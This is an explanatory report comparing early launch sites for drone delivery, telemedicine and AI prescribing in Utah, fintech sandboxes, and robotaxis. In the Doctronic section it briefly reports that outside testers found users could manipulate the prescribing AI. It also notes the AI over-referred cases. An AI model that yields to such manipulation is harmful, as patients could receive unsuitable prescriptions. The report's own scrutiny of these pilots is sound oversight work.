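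UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, wanted to speed up HIV testing for children in Malawi by flying samples to laboratories. With the country's aviation authority, it set up a corridor near the capital, Lilongwe, where companies could test drones. Operators had to call air traffic control before flying. Those that showed they could fly safely there could then seek permission to work elsewhere in the country.

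Malawi and Rwanda both had an urgent medical need and a flexible regulator, but Malawi started with test flights, while Rwanda started with a delivery service. One likely reason is that Rwanda's government had agreed to buy a minimum number of deliveries. Malawi's regulator got more evidence before drones flew widely, but evidence about hospitals and patients came sooner in Rwanda.

### Did other regulators accept the results?

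There is clearer evidence that other countries copied Rwanda's rules than that they relied on its flight record. A Tanzanian aviation official said Tanzania had used Rwanda's and Kenya's work as models for its own regulations, according to the World Economic Forum's *What the world can learn from Rwanda's approach to drones*.

Zipline still had to follow US rules despite its record in Africa. By 2022 it was operating in Utah and North Carolina, but it needed waivers to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. Its African record may have helped it win particular approvals, a much weaker form of acceptance than an exemption. Matternet's experience in Switzerland seems to have helped it more in the US. The Forum reported that the FAA selected Matternet for two pilot projects largely because of its work with the Swiss risk assessment.

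### The testing-ground objection

Some supporters of drone delivery openly describe Africa as a useful place for the industry to test its products. The World Economic Forum's *Africa is helping the drone industry get off the ground*, written from the perspective of Zipline's partner Gavi, the vaccine alliance, calls the challenges of working in poor countries a "testing ground". The Forum's article on Rwanda's approach advertises "a sandbox to test their ideas", with access to airspace that companies could not easily get in the United States or Europe. In *Rwanda could become a model for drone regulation* (Cheney, 2018), Erica Kochi of UNICEF says that many of the governments UNICEF works with have fewer restrictions.

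Critics object that people in poor countries bear the risks of an unproven technology while foreign companies gain the experience. MIT Technology Review also found that many Rwandans were privately sceptical of spending on drones when the country still needed ambulances and health workers. It reported that few people dared to criticise government programmes openly in a "highly authoritarian state", which makes the lack of public opposition hard to interpret.

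Rwandan officials replied that the country was building an industry of its own. Jean de Dieu Rurangirwa, then the technology minister, said the government was working to build on Zipline's success and "nurture a drone industry". There is some support for this in the growth of Charis, a Rwandan drone company founded in 2014, which made more than 1,200 flights in 2018 and mapped over 20,000 hectares. The rules were also not lax for everyone, since Rwandan law sets a prison term of three to five years for flying a drone without authorisation, according to allAfrica's *Why Drone Use is Tightly Regulated*.

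Gavi argued that both sides benefit, and the fall in deaths is the best evidence for this. Rwandan patients gained a great deal from the service, and they got it early. But nobody had that evidence in 2016, when the government took the risk. The evidence also does not show whether spending the same money on ambulances would have saved more lives. Nisingizwe and colleagues left cost-effectiveness to future research. A later review, *Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa*, cautions that faster delivery matters only if it improves treatment, stocks or diagnosis.

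In February 2026 Rwanda signed an agreement with Zipline to extend the service to the whole country, a goal they had also announced in 2022. The US State Department will pay for the infrastructure from a $150 million award to Zipline, and Rwanda will pay the running costs. A third base, in the western district of Karongi, will serve about 60 larger health facilities and 200 health posts.

Zipline will also bring its newer drones for cities to Kigali, this time after introducing them in the United States, where they already deliver food and shopping. But the company will open its first overseas research and development centre in Rwanda, to test aircraft and new safety systems, so the country will still be an early site for some of Zipline's technology.

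## Where did telemedicine and AI prescribing start, and why?

Telemedicine, in which a doctor treats a patient from a distance, began in places where doctors and patients could not easily meet. It became common in cities much later, after governments changed the rules on licences and payment. Only licensed professionals may prescribe, and AI prescribing started in Utah partly because the state had an office that could help a company get an exemption.

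### A reservation, an Arctic town and prisons

In the 1970s, NASA, the federal Indian Health Service and the Papago people (now the Tohono O'odham Nation) ran STARPAHC on a reservation in southern Arizona. Paramedics drove a van with X-ray and heart-monitoring equipment between villages, and a microwave link connected them to hospital doctors. The villages were far from specialists, and NASA wanted to learn how to care for astronauts.

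Distance was also a problem in northern Norway. From about 1990, pathologists in Tromsø used a remote-controlled microscope to examine tissue for surgeons in Kirkenes, several hundred kilometres away, while the patient was still on the operating table. In Texas, a state university hospital began treating prisoners by video in 1994. Video consultations avoid the need for guards and a vehicle to take prisoners to hospital.

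Many other remote places needed such a service just as much but did not get one. In these three, public bodies paid for the care and employed many of the doctors, so nobody had to persuade a private insurer to cover it. Many American projects of the 1970s relied on temporary grants and closed when the money ran out.

### Licences and payment

In the United States, a doctor generally needs a licence from the state where the patient is, so a dermatologist in Phoenix needs a Utah licence to see a patient in Utah by video. Since 2017 an agreement between states has made it quicker to get several licences, but the doctor still needs one for each state. Large services were therefore easier to build within one state, or inside a federal system such as the one for military veterans, where doctors have been able to treat patients by video across state lines since 2018.

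Payment rules were just as restrictive. Before 2020, Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, generally paid for a video consultation only if the patient was in a rural area and had gone to a clinic or another approved site. Norway had removed a similar obstacle in 1996 by introducing official fees for telemedicine.

In March 2020, because of the pandemic, Medicare began paying for video consultations with patients at home anywhere in the country, and many states temporarily accepted doctors licensed elsewhere. Medicare's telehealth visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020, according to the US health department. The new rules don't explain the whole rise, because the pandemic also greatly increased demand. But people in cities used telemedicine more than people in rural areas, where internet connections are often worse. Medicare's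 earlier payment rules had been a major reason telemedicine was concentrated in rural areas.

Most states later let their licensing waivers expire, while Congress repeatedly extended Medicare's temporary rules.

### GP at Hand and its patients

The first people to use a new medical service can differ from later users even within one city. GP at Hand opened in London in November 2017 as a partnership between a National Health Service (NHS) practice in Fulham and Babylon, a company whose app offered video appointments and a chatbot for checking symptoms. Since 2015, English practices had been allowed to accept patients from outside their area, so people across London could join if they left their existing practice.

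An independent evaluation published for the NHS in 2019 by the research company Ipsos MORI found that more than nine in ten of the service's patients were under 45, and that they were generally healthier than patients elsewhere. An app appeals to younger people, and the service had also initially advised that it might be less suitable for some groups, including pregnant women, people with dementia and frail older people.

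Other doctors accused GP at Hand of taking the easiest patients. The NHS pays practices largely according to the number of patients on their lists, with adjustments for age and other factors, so critics feared that other practices would be left with the patients who cost most to treat. A good safety record among healthy 30-year-olds is also weak evidence of how well a video service would look after an 80-year-old who takes six medicines.

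### How Utah grants an exemption

At GP at Hand, doctors still decided on the treatment. Utah has gone further by allowing AI to make some of those decisions. Its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an exemption for a medical product works like this:

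1. A company tells the office what its product does and which state rule stands in the way.
2. Independent clinicians review the plan, and the company revises it. A working group from the state's medical licensing board now comments too.
3. The office and the agency responsible for the rule, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, sign an agreement with the company.
4. The company can then treat real patients for up to 12 months and must report to the office every month. It may ask for up to two extensions of a year each.

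The office can end an agreement at any time. The exemption covers only the state's enforcement of particular rules, so patients can still sue. Each prescription also goes out under a supervising physician's name and licence, even if the physician has not looked at it first.

States license doctors, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. An AI that prescribes could be subject to both state and federal rules, and a state cannot waive the federal ones. Doctronic, the first company in the scheme, considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

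New York-based Doctronic approached Utah itself. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company chose Utah partly because the state had the "most mature AI sandbox", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sandbox seems to explain the choice better than unusual need does. State officials emphasise long waits and a shortage of doctors, but other states have these problems too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) puts the share of Utah adults without a primary care provider at 22.1 percent, within the range of national estimates of about 10 to 25 percent.

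### Doctronic's prescription renewals

The office dates Doctronic's pilot from October 2025, and the service launched in December, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). It can renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new medicine or change a dose. The list excludes controlled drugs, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory tests.

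A patient first proves their identity online. The chatbot then asks about the medicine and the patient's medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal. Otherwise it passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. At first a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second phase the AI sends renewals itself and physicians review them soon afterwards, and in the third they check only a random sample. (Fierce Healthcare reported that physicians would already be checking just 10 percent in the second phase.)

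Originally, Doctronic could move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. That averages little more than one prescription for each of the 190 medicines, and a few popular drugs could have accounted for most of them. The office later began requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, and it must still approve the move.

### Results from the first five months

The state published early results in May 2026, when physicians were still checking every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the other 9 percent, which a second physician then reviewed. In 97 percent of cases, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate.

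If the AI had worked alone, it would have sent the renewals that the first physician questioned straight to the pharmacy. These were about 6.5 percent of all requests (9 percent of 72 percent). Neither physician approved about 2 percent of all requests that the AI would have renewed.

In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that physician reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement among physicians is a useful benchmark for the AI's judgement, but not for harm to patients. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information that the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about an important symptom, the reviewer might not have known. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

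The AI was often too cautious. Physicians considered 31 percent of its referrals to them unnecessary. The office called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would make it more convenient, but the early results would then come from a different version of the system than the one in use.

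After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found that people who tried to manipulate the system might succeed, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

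### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the request. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that assessment, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

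The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Medical professionals had also examined the plan before the launch. This was a good answer for the first phase, but the board was objecting to renewals without a doctor's assessment, which the later phases were designed to allow.

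The office addressed that objection more directly in its May memorandum. Doctronic could see which medicines a patient had collected, but not necessarily the patient's full health record, including laboratory results and doctors' notes. The office pointed out that other prescribers often lack those records too. Utah pharmacists, for example, can already give some emergency refills without contacting a doctor.

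The office acknowledged that the comparison is limited. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and an emergency department doctor can examine them. Drug Topics (2026) published a similar objection, that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's AI cannot. The office also accepted that a full record matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

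It nevertheless decided not to require access to records, because that would exclude some of the people the pilot was meant to help. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, and record the reasons of those who declined. It argued that the remaining risk was probably worth taking for the evidence the pilot would produce. It said this evidence was needed partly because of an "unknown self-selection bias in users". As at GP at Hand, people who choose the service may differ from those who don't.

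The board's criticism led to changes. The office removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines. It proposed that the AI ask patients about signs of bleeding before renewing certain blood thinners, and refer those with any signs to a physician. State officials and the board also set up their joint working group.

Liability was also in dispute. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later agreement with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its terms to limit liability for medical harm.

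Other critics worried more about what would follow the pilot. Michelle Mello of Stanford University warned that companies might significantly change an AI after its approval without the same scrutiny, TechTarget reported. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants AIs to have to meet common standards before they can practise, much as doctors must qualify for a licence.

### Nolla Health's acne pilot

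Renewing a prescription relies on a doctor's earlier decision. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI makes that first decision, for adults with mild to moderate acne. Nolla started in Norway, where it treated more than 50,000 patients in six months, Athletech News reported. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said acne was a good place to start because creams and gels treat it well, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

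Patients pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face. The AI assesses the acne and chooses from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. It cannot prescribe pills, and it must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Patients check in every week, and those who aren't improving go to a clinician.

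Supervision is due to loosen in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued.
- In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, every day.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

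It is unclear whether the 500 include the first 100. KSL reported that the middle stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, so it would end at about the 600th. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also gives a looser timetable, with weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly samples in the third. On that timetable, a patient could use an unsuitable treatment for several days before anyone noticed. The state requires two physicians to approve each of the earliest prescriptions. To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a case that it should have refused or referred.

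### What 100 or 500 patients can reveal

Suppose the treatment seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of the first 100 patients is seriously harmed is 0.999^100, or about 90.5 percent. The pilot would have only about a 9.5 percent chance of including even one case.

The chance rises to 39 percent with 500 patients and 45 percent with 600, so the pilot would be more likely than not to reach its lightest level of supervision without encountering the harm. About 3,000 patients would be needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. For Doctronic, if the harm occurred in one prescription in 1,000, 250 prescriptions in a group of medicines would give a 22 percent chance of seeing it.

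These figures hold only if someone notices the harm and connects it with the treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes only if the company "becomes aware" of them. In Nolla's first stage, a physician will probably also stop many bad prescriptions before they hurt anyone. As with a robotaxi that has a safety driver, the first 100 cases therefore reveal little about how the AI performs alone.

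Sampling makes rare errors even harder to find. In the final stage, the state requires Nolla's physicians to check at least 10 percent of prescriptions. If 1 prescription in 1,000 contained an error that only a reviewer would spot, the AI would have to issue about 30,000 prescriptions before a 10 percent sample had a 95 percent chance of including one. Complaints and the weekly check-ins could reveal some problems sooner.

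A small number of cases is more likely to reveal common errors than rare ones. If the AI chose badly for 1 patient in 20, the first 100 cases would almost certainly include at least one bad choice. Fadul also said that Nolla had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests could reveal rarer mistakes in judgement, but not allergic reactions to a cream, because nobody used the cream during testing.

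Acne is a sensible place to accept this uncertainty because the treatments are fairly safe and a patient can usually stop using a cream if it causes problems, whereas a mistake with a drug that prevents blood clots can be fatal. Nolla hopes eventually to treat patients as young as 13, and Fadul sees potential in treating urinary infections and influenza. Good results with adult acne would not establish that the AI could safely treat teenagers or these infections.

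### Beyond the first pilots

Utah is already allowing more uses. Legion Health has an agreement to renew psychiatric medicines, and in October 2026 the state announced two more pilots alongside Nolla's, one for prescription renewals and one for pelvic floor therapy. All three pilots could eventually provide care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Texas and Wyoming have similar exemption schemes, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. As with telemedicine, a company that wants to expand has to deal with each state's rules separately.

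In November, Utah's AI office published a draft law on medical AI for the legislature's 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft separates systems that only advise a clinician from those that act before a clinician has reviewed the decision. A review would count as meaningful only if it covered "the specific output for the specific individual" before that output reached the patient, so checking a weekly sample afterwards would not qualify.

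## Where was new financial technology first allowed, and what did regulators learn?

Mobile money launched in Kenya in 2007, after one company sought to offer it and the central bank gave permission by letter. The country did not yet have a law covering it. In 2016 the United Kingdom's regulator opened the first formal regulatory sandbox for financial firms and invited companies to apply.

### How M-Pesa got permission

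M-Pesa is a mobile money service in Kenya. A customer hands cash to an agent, often a shop that sells phone credit, and the agent adds the same amount to the customer's phone account. The customer can then send the money by phone to someone in another town, who collects cash from an agent there.

The idea came from Vodafone, the British company that part-owned Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile network. Hughes and Lonie (2007), who helped develop the project, explain in *M-PESA* that a project like this would normally have lost company funding to more profitable ones. A UK government fund for projects in Africa and South Asia contributed nearly £1 million, which Vodafone matched. The original plan was to let people repay small loans by phone. The pilot was meant to last several months but took almost two years, and the team shifted its attention to the money that city workers were already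 sending home.

Kenya had only 1.5 bank branches for every 100,000 people, according to *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study by Kenya's central bank and the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks. In 2006, just 19 percent of the population had a bank account, but 27 percent owned a mobile phone and another 27 percent could use a friend's or relative's. Most people who sent money within the country sent it with someone they knew or through a bus company.

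Safaricom approached the Central Bank of Kenya about its planned mobile money service in August 2006. Officials wanted to know whether the service was banking, whether criminals could use it to launder money, and what would happen if the technology failed. The central bank's lawyers concluded in January 2007 that it was not banking. Customers' money would sit in a trust account at a commercial bank, where Safaricom could not lend or spend it and nobody would earn interest on it.

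That left the central bank unsure of its own powers. It had drafted a bill on payment systems, but Parliament had not passed it, and nobody had tested how far the bank's existing authority reached beyond banks. Officials were at first content not to interfere. Safaricom wanted more certainty, so in February 2007 the acting governor signed a short "letter of no objection". It required the company to protect customers against fraud and loss, guard against money laundering, keep records for the authorities and obey existing law. M-Pesa launched the next month.

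The trust account gave customers much of the protection that a law might have. Ndung'u (2017), who became central bank governor at about the time of the launch, points out in *M-Pesa* that Safaricom's creditors could not have claimed customers' money if the company had gone bankrupt. The central bank also capped the size of transactions and raised the caps as its confidence grew.

### What Kenya's central bank learned

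Within two years of its launch, M-Pesa had more than five million customers, more than all of Kenya's banks combined. The banks complained that Safaricom, which ran M-Pesa, was doing banking business without a bank's obligations, and that it could use agents to handle cash while they could not. In December 2008 the finance minister ordered an audit and told reporters, "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well."

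The central bank could point to monthly reports from Safaricom and to a survey of over 3,000 users, more than 80 percent of whom were happy with the service. Satisfied customers are weak evidence about a failure that hasn't happened yet, though. The bank had also relied on a technical audit by Consult Hyperion, a consultancy that, according to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, had developed the software itself. (Hughes and Lonie name a different developer, Sagentia.)

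The survey also found that 21 percent of users were storing money in M-Pesa, which the central bank had approved as a way to send money. Officials learned from the live service, but only after the minister's intervention pushed them to analyse how long money stayed in accounts and ask Safaricom how it handled complaints. They then made both checks part of their regular supervision.

*Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (di Castri, Gidvani and Muthiora, 2014) reports that Kenya had 12.5 million active mobile money customers by March 2014. Ndung'u credits M-Pesa with much of the rise in the share of adults with access to formal financial services, from about 26 percent in 2006 to 75 percent in 2016. He was defending his own record, and some lenders had also begun to drop minimum balances and cut fees, but few other changes could have reached so many people so quickly.

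### From application to exit in the UK sandbox

The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) calls Kenya's method "test and learn", in which a regulator makes special arrangements for one business at a time. A sandbox is a standing programme with application rounds and entry criteria. The UK's belongs to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, describe how it works. For a start-up that wants to offer interest-free advances on people's salaries, as one participant did, the steps would be:

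1. **Application.** The start-up explains the product, how it would benefit consumers, how it would run the test, and how it would protect customers and compensate them if something went wrong.
2. **Selection.** The FCA decides whether the product is a genuine innovation and whether the firm needs its help. It excludes some activities altogether, including taking deposits and underwriting insurance.
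3. **Testing.** A case officer helps the firm design the test and get authorisation. The firm then serves a limited number of customers for about six months and reports regularly to the FCA.
4. **Exit.** The firm submits a final report and can apply for permanent authorisation.

According to Knight and Mitchell's *The Sandbox Paradox*, the FCA negotiates the customer limits with each firm. Relief from rules also varies. Much of the benefit to firms is advice, because a firm unsure how an old rule applies to a new product can ask the people who enforce it. Customers still take a risk, because the FCA does not insure them against losses.

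In the first five rounds, between 2016 and 2019, the FCA accepted 118 of the 375 firms that applied to its sandbox. It assessed its own scheme in a 2017 report. The FCA publishes the names of the firms it accepts but not of those it rejects, so outsiders cannot compare firms that narrowly got in with those that narrowly missed out, which would be one of the better ways to measure the sandbox's effect.

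Other countries have used the word "sandbox" for quite different schemes. Under Australia's original version, which ran from 2016 to 2020, a firm that met the conditions only had to notify the regulator before starting. Officials didn't have to choose firms, but they had less contact with the firms they were supposed to learn from.

### How the idea spread

By 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 sandboxes for financial technology in 57 countries. More than half were created in 2018 and 2019, and about 70 percent were in emerging and developing economies. Some governments set them up to show that they were open to innovation or to keep up with their neighbours. Sandboxes have since spread to other fields, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to provide them for AI.

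Some regulators set up sandboxes that no companies used. The World Bank advises countries with few fintech firms to consider cheaper methods first, such as an office that answers companies' questions. A sandbox needs staff who can judge each product and supervise each test. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and the University of Cambridge said they had significantly underestimated the resources required.

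Arizona became the first US state to create a sandbox in March 2018, the same month its governor signed his second order on self-driving cars. The sandbox covered money transfers, consumer lending and investment advice. The attorney general had 90 days to decide on an application and limited the number of customers and the size of their transactions. Wyoming and Utah followed in 2019.

### What the sandbox did for British firms

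Cornelli and colleagues examined whether the UK sandbox helped firms raise money. They found 106 of the 118 accepted firms in PitchBook, a commercial database of investments. They removed large companies and those with incomplete records, then followed the remaining 56 firms from the start of 2014 to mid-2019.

Firms entered the sandbox in five groups over two and a half years, which let the researchers compare firms already in it with those that would join later. They also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms outside it that were similar in age, industry, location and stage of business, and had chief executives of the same sex.

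Both comparisons gave nearly the same result. After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15 percent more capital, or roughly $700,000 for an average deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter, normally 6.1 percent, rose by about 3 percentage points. Most of the effect came within two years. It was larger for young and small firms, and for investors who were foreign or new to the company. This fits the researchers' explanation that the FCA's involvement reassured investors who knew little about the firm.

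About 75 percent of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60 percent of the matched firms outside the sandbox.

The funding result is more convincing than the survival result. Firms that joined the sandbox later had also passed the FCA's selection, and those that joined earlier had not been raising more money before they entered. The survival result relies on a comparison with outside firms, which the FCA had not selected and some of which it may have rejected. If officials were good at spotting promising companies, the firms they picked would have lasted longer even if the sandbox had not helped them. The researchers caution that entry was not random.

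These results don't show how customers fared. A lender can attract investors and stay in business for years while its borrowers get into financial difficulty. The researchers wrote that it was too early to measure the effect on consumers or financial stability.

### Did regulation improve?

In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the law professor Hilary Allen reviewed a decade of evidence. She accepts that sandboxes help the firms inside them, but she found no good evidence that sandboxes had improved regulation or that the public had benefited from the firms' products.

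Allen also doubts that regulators see a fair sample of the industry. Firms have little reason to apply if their product already complies with the law or if they claim the law doesn't cover them, and the second group may be the one regulators most need to understand. Officials then choose among the firms that do apply, so the sample has a form of site selection bias.

She argues that officials' relationship with a firm can distort what they learn. After choosing and promoting the firm, they want it to succeed, and they may depend on it to explain its own technology. Officials can learn about new products by talking to companies, without suspending any rules.

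The World Bank's report is more positive, saying that sandboxes have given officials practical knowledge and, in some countries, evidence for changing the rules. But some of the policymakers the Bank interviewed attributed those changes to open discussion with firms, which supports Allen's point that the exemptions may not be what makes sandboxes useful.

Canada's experience with cryptocurrency trading platforms is a more direct test of what regulators learn. Allen draws on research by Doug Sarro, another law professor, into sandboxes run by the country's provincial securities regulators. When the trial periods ended, the platforms still could not comply with the ordinary rules. Enforcing those rules would in practice have closed the businesses, and the regulators kept the exemptions instead. Years of close contact with the platforms had given the regulators little early warning of risks.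 Sarro found that they tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional finance, or after customers had suffered enough harm to draw public attention.

### The race to relax rules

Allen (2019) had earlier warned in *Sandbox Boundaries* that sandboxes could set off a race to relax rules. If firms can choose where to launch, governments may compete for them by lowering standards. The resulting harm can cross borders, particularly if a risky product destabilises the wider financial system. A government that expects its citizens to be harmed anyway may loosen its rules too, to gain the jobs and tax revenue. This competition also gives regulators a reason not to share what they learn.

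Arizona's experience has not supported this so far. Only six firms had joined the state's sandbox by the time of the 2019 article, and Allen conceded that such a small scheme was unlikely to start a harmful race. By April 2025 it had one current participant and 13 former ones. A state sandbox gives a firm access only to that state's residents, so it has little appeal for an online lender that wants customers across the country. Founders also care about where they live and whom they can hire.

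Supporters of sandboxes reply that legislation is often worse. Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor whom Allen quotes, argues that legislation on AI moves too slowly and is hard to change once passed, while regulators can adapt a sandbox quickly and use it to find dangers before a product reaches everyone. Caps on customer numbers limit how many people a faulty product can hurt during the test. They offer much less protection if, as in Canada, the exemption continues after the trial and the business keeps growing.

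Knight and Mitchell also think a well-designed sandbox can benefit consumers. They worry more about unfairness to competitors, because a firm admitted to one has lower costs and a sign of official approval that its rivals lack.

The World Bank suggests that countries could avoid competing on standards by running sandboxes together, so that a firm refused in one country could not enter through another. The main attempt, by a group of regulators that the FCA helped to found called the Global Financial Innovation Network, has gone badly. The network opened applications for joint tests in October 2020 and received 38, of which nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. Each firm had to satisfy every country's requirements separately, and Allen found no sign of a second round.

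### Digital loans in Kenya and India

Kenya also adopted automated lending early, and other places later had similar problems despite its experience. In November 2012 the Commercial Bank of Africa, which held M-Pesa's trust account, launched M-Shwari, a savings and loan service that customers used through M-Pesa. Lenders could judge borrowers from their payment and savings records instead of asking for collateral. M-Shwari had over 14 million customers by January 2016. The average loan was $31, and borrowers took an average of 26 days to repay.

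The risks that Ndung'u says the central bank worked to control at this stage included system failures and payments that might not settle, but not loans that people could not afford. Other companies, many of them outside the central bank's supervision, soon offered loans through phone apps.

Borrowers in Kenya were visibly under strain fairly early. In 2018 CGAP, a financial inclusion research group based at the World Bank, published a survey showing that about half the country's digital borrowers had repaid late and about 12 percent had defaulted. In April 2020, after public complaints, the central bank stopped unregulated lenders from reporting borrowers to credit bureaus. It did not get the power to license those lenders until December 2021.

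In December 2020 the Reserve Bank of India warned the public about loan apps that charged excessive interest, hid fees and used abusive methods to collect debts. It set up a working group the following month and issued rules in 2022. Indian officials acted after the harm had appeared in India, whatever they knew about Kenya. Knowing more might not have prevented the harm, because many of the apps were operating illegally and would not have applied for permission.

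## Do rules, demand or infrastructure decide the first place?

The table compares the best-known early launch of each of the four technologies.

| | Robotaxis | Drone delivery | AI prescribing | Mobile money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early site | Phoenix, 2020 | Rwanda, 2016 | Utah, 2025 | Kenya, 2007 |
| Law at launch | Governor's orders allowed driverless cars if companies certified themselves | New drone rules would have barred the flights, but government aircraft were exempt | Only licensed professionals could prescribe, but the state could grant exemptions | No law covered it; the central bank wrote a letter of no objection |
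| Demand | Large market, no unusual need | Urgent need for blood in rural hospitals | Shortage of doctors, as in other states | Strong: few bank accounts, many workers sending money home |
| Physical conditions | Dry weather, wide and fairly new roads | Poor roads, quiet skies, short distances | Little needed beyond an internet connection | Few bank branches, many phones |
| Who approached whom | Governor courted companies; Waymo chose from several candidates | Zipline and the health ministry negotiated; first approach unclear | Doctronic approached the state | Safaricom approached the central bank |
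| Developer's home | California, the neighbouring state | California | New York | Kenya, with a British part-owner |

Only Rwanda and Kenya had an unusually strong need. Weather and terrain mattered for the cars and drones but hardly for the software. Three of the four developers launched away from home. Officials had explicitly agreed to all four services. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a service that never got permission would not be in the table.

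Kenya is included because mobile money succeeded there, although it was not strictly first. *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite* (Evans and Pirchio, 2015) dates the first schemes in the Philippines and South Africa to late 2004, more than two years before Kenya's M-Pesa. The Philippine scheme grew slowly and the South African one failed.

### Permission without a service

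In 2011 Nevada became the first US state to pass a law allowing companies to test self-driving cars. Google tested there after meeting resistance in California, according to Xconomy's *What Are the Nation's Top Cities and Regions for Driverless Tech?* (2017). Toews pointed out that Las Vegas also had an ideal climate, a flat grid of streets and plenty of tourists. But 14 years passed before Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened a driverless service to the public there. Fortune (2025) reported that the cars would run only between approved locations such as hotels, and the rides were free. In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved paid driverless services by Tesla, Waymo and Aviari in the county that includes Las Vegas.

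Most of that delay is weak evidence about Nevada, because no company had a driverless service to offer the general public anywhere until 2020. The five years after the Phoenix service opened are harder to explain, because Las Vegas had similar weather and an older law, although it was a smaller market.

Florida had lenient laws, mild weather and a state senator, Jeff Brandes, who championed autonomous vehicles, according to Axios' *Nothing but sunshine for AVs in Florida* (2019). Yet in August 2023 the public could hail a driverless car only in Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin, according to Axios' *Robotaxis hit the accelerator in growing list of cities nationwide* (2023).

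California, by contrast, became Waymo's largest market despite heavy regulation. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in nine states and the District of Columbia as of January 2026 and describes California's system as the most elaborate and prescriptive. Those rules delayed paid driverless rides but did not keep companies away from a rich state where many of them had their headquarters.

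The comparison describes the rules in 2026, so it can't show what rules companies faced when they chose their first cities. Texas, for example, has required a permit for driverless cars only since September 2025, after services had started in Austin. Ahsan and colleagues link the change to growing deployment and safety concerns, which suggests that deployment in Texas helped bring about the rules.

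### Strict, unclear and missing rules

An unfinished rule can be worse for a company than a strict one. California's requirement of 50,000 test miles is expensive to meet, but a company knows what it has to do and can plan for it, whereas no amount of testing will satisfy a rule that isn't finished.

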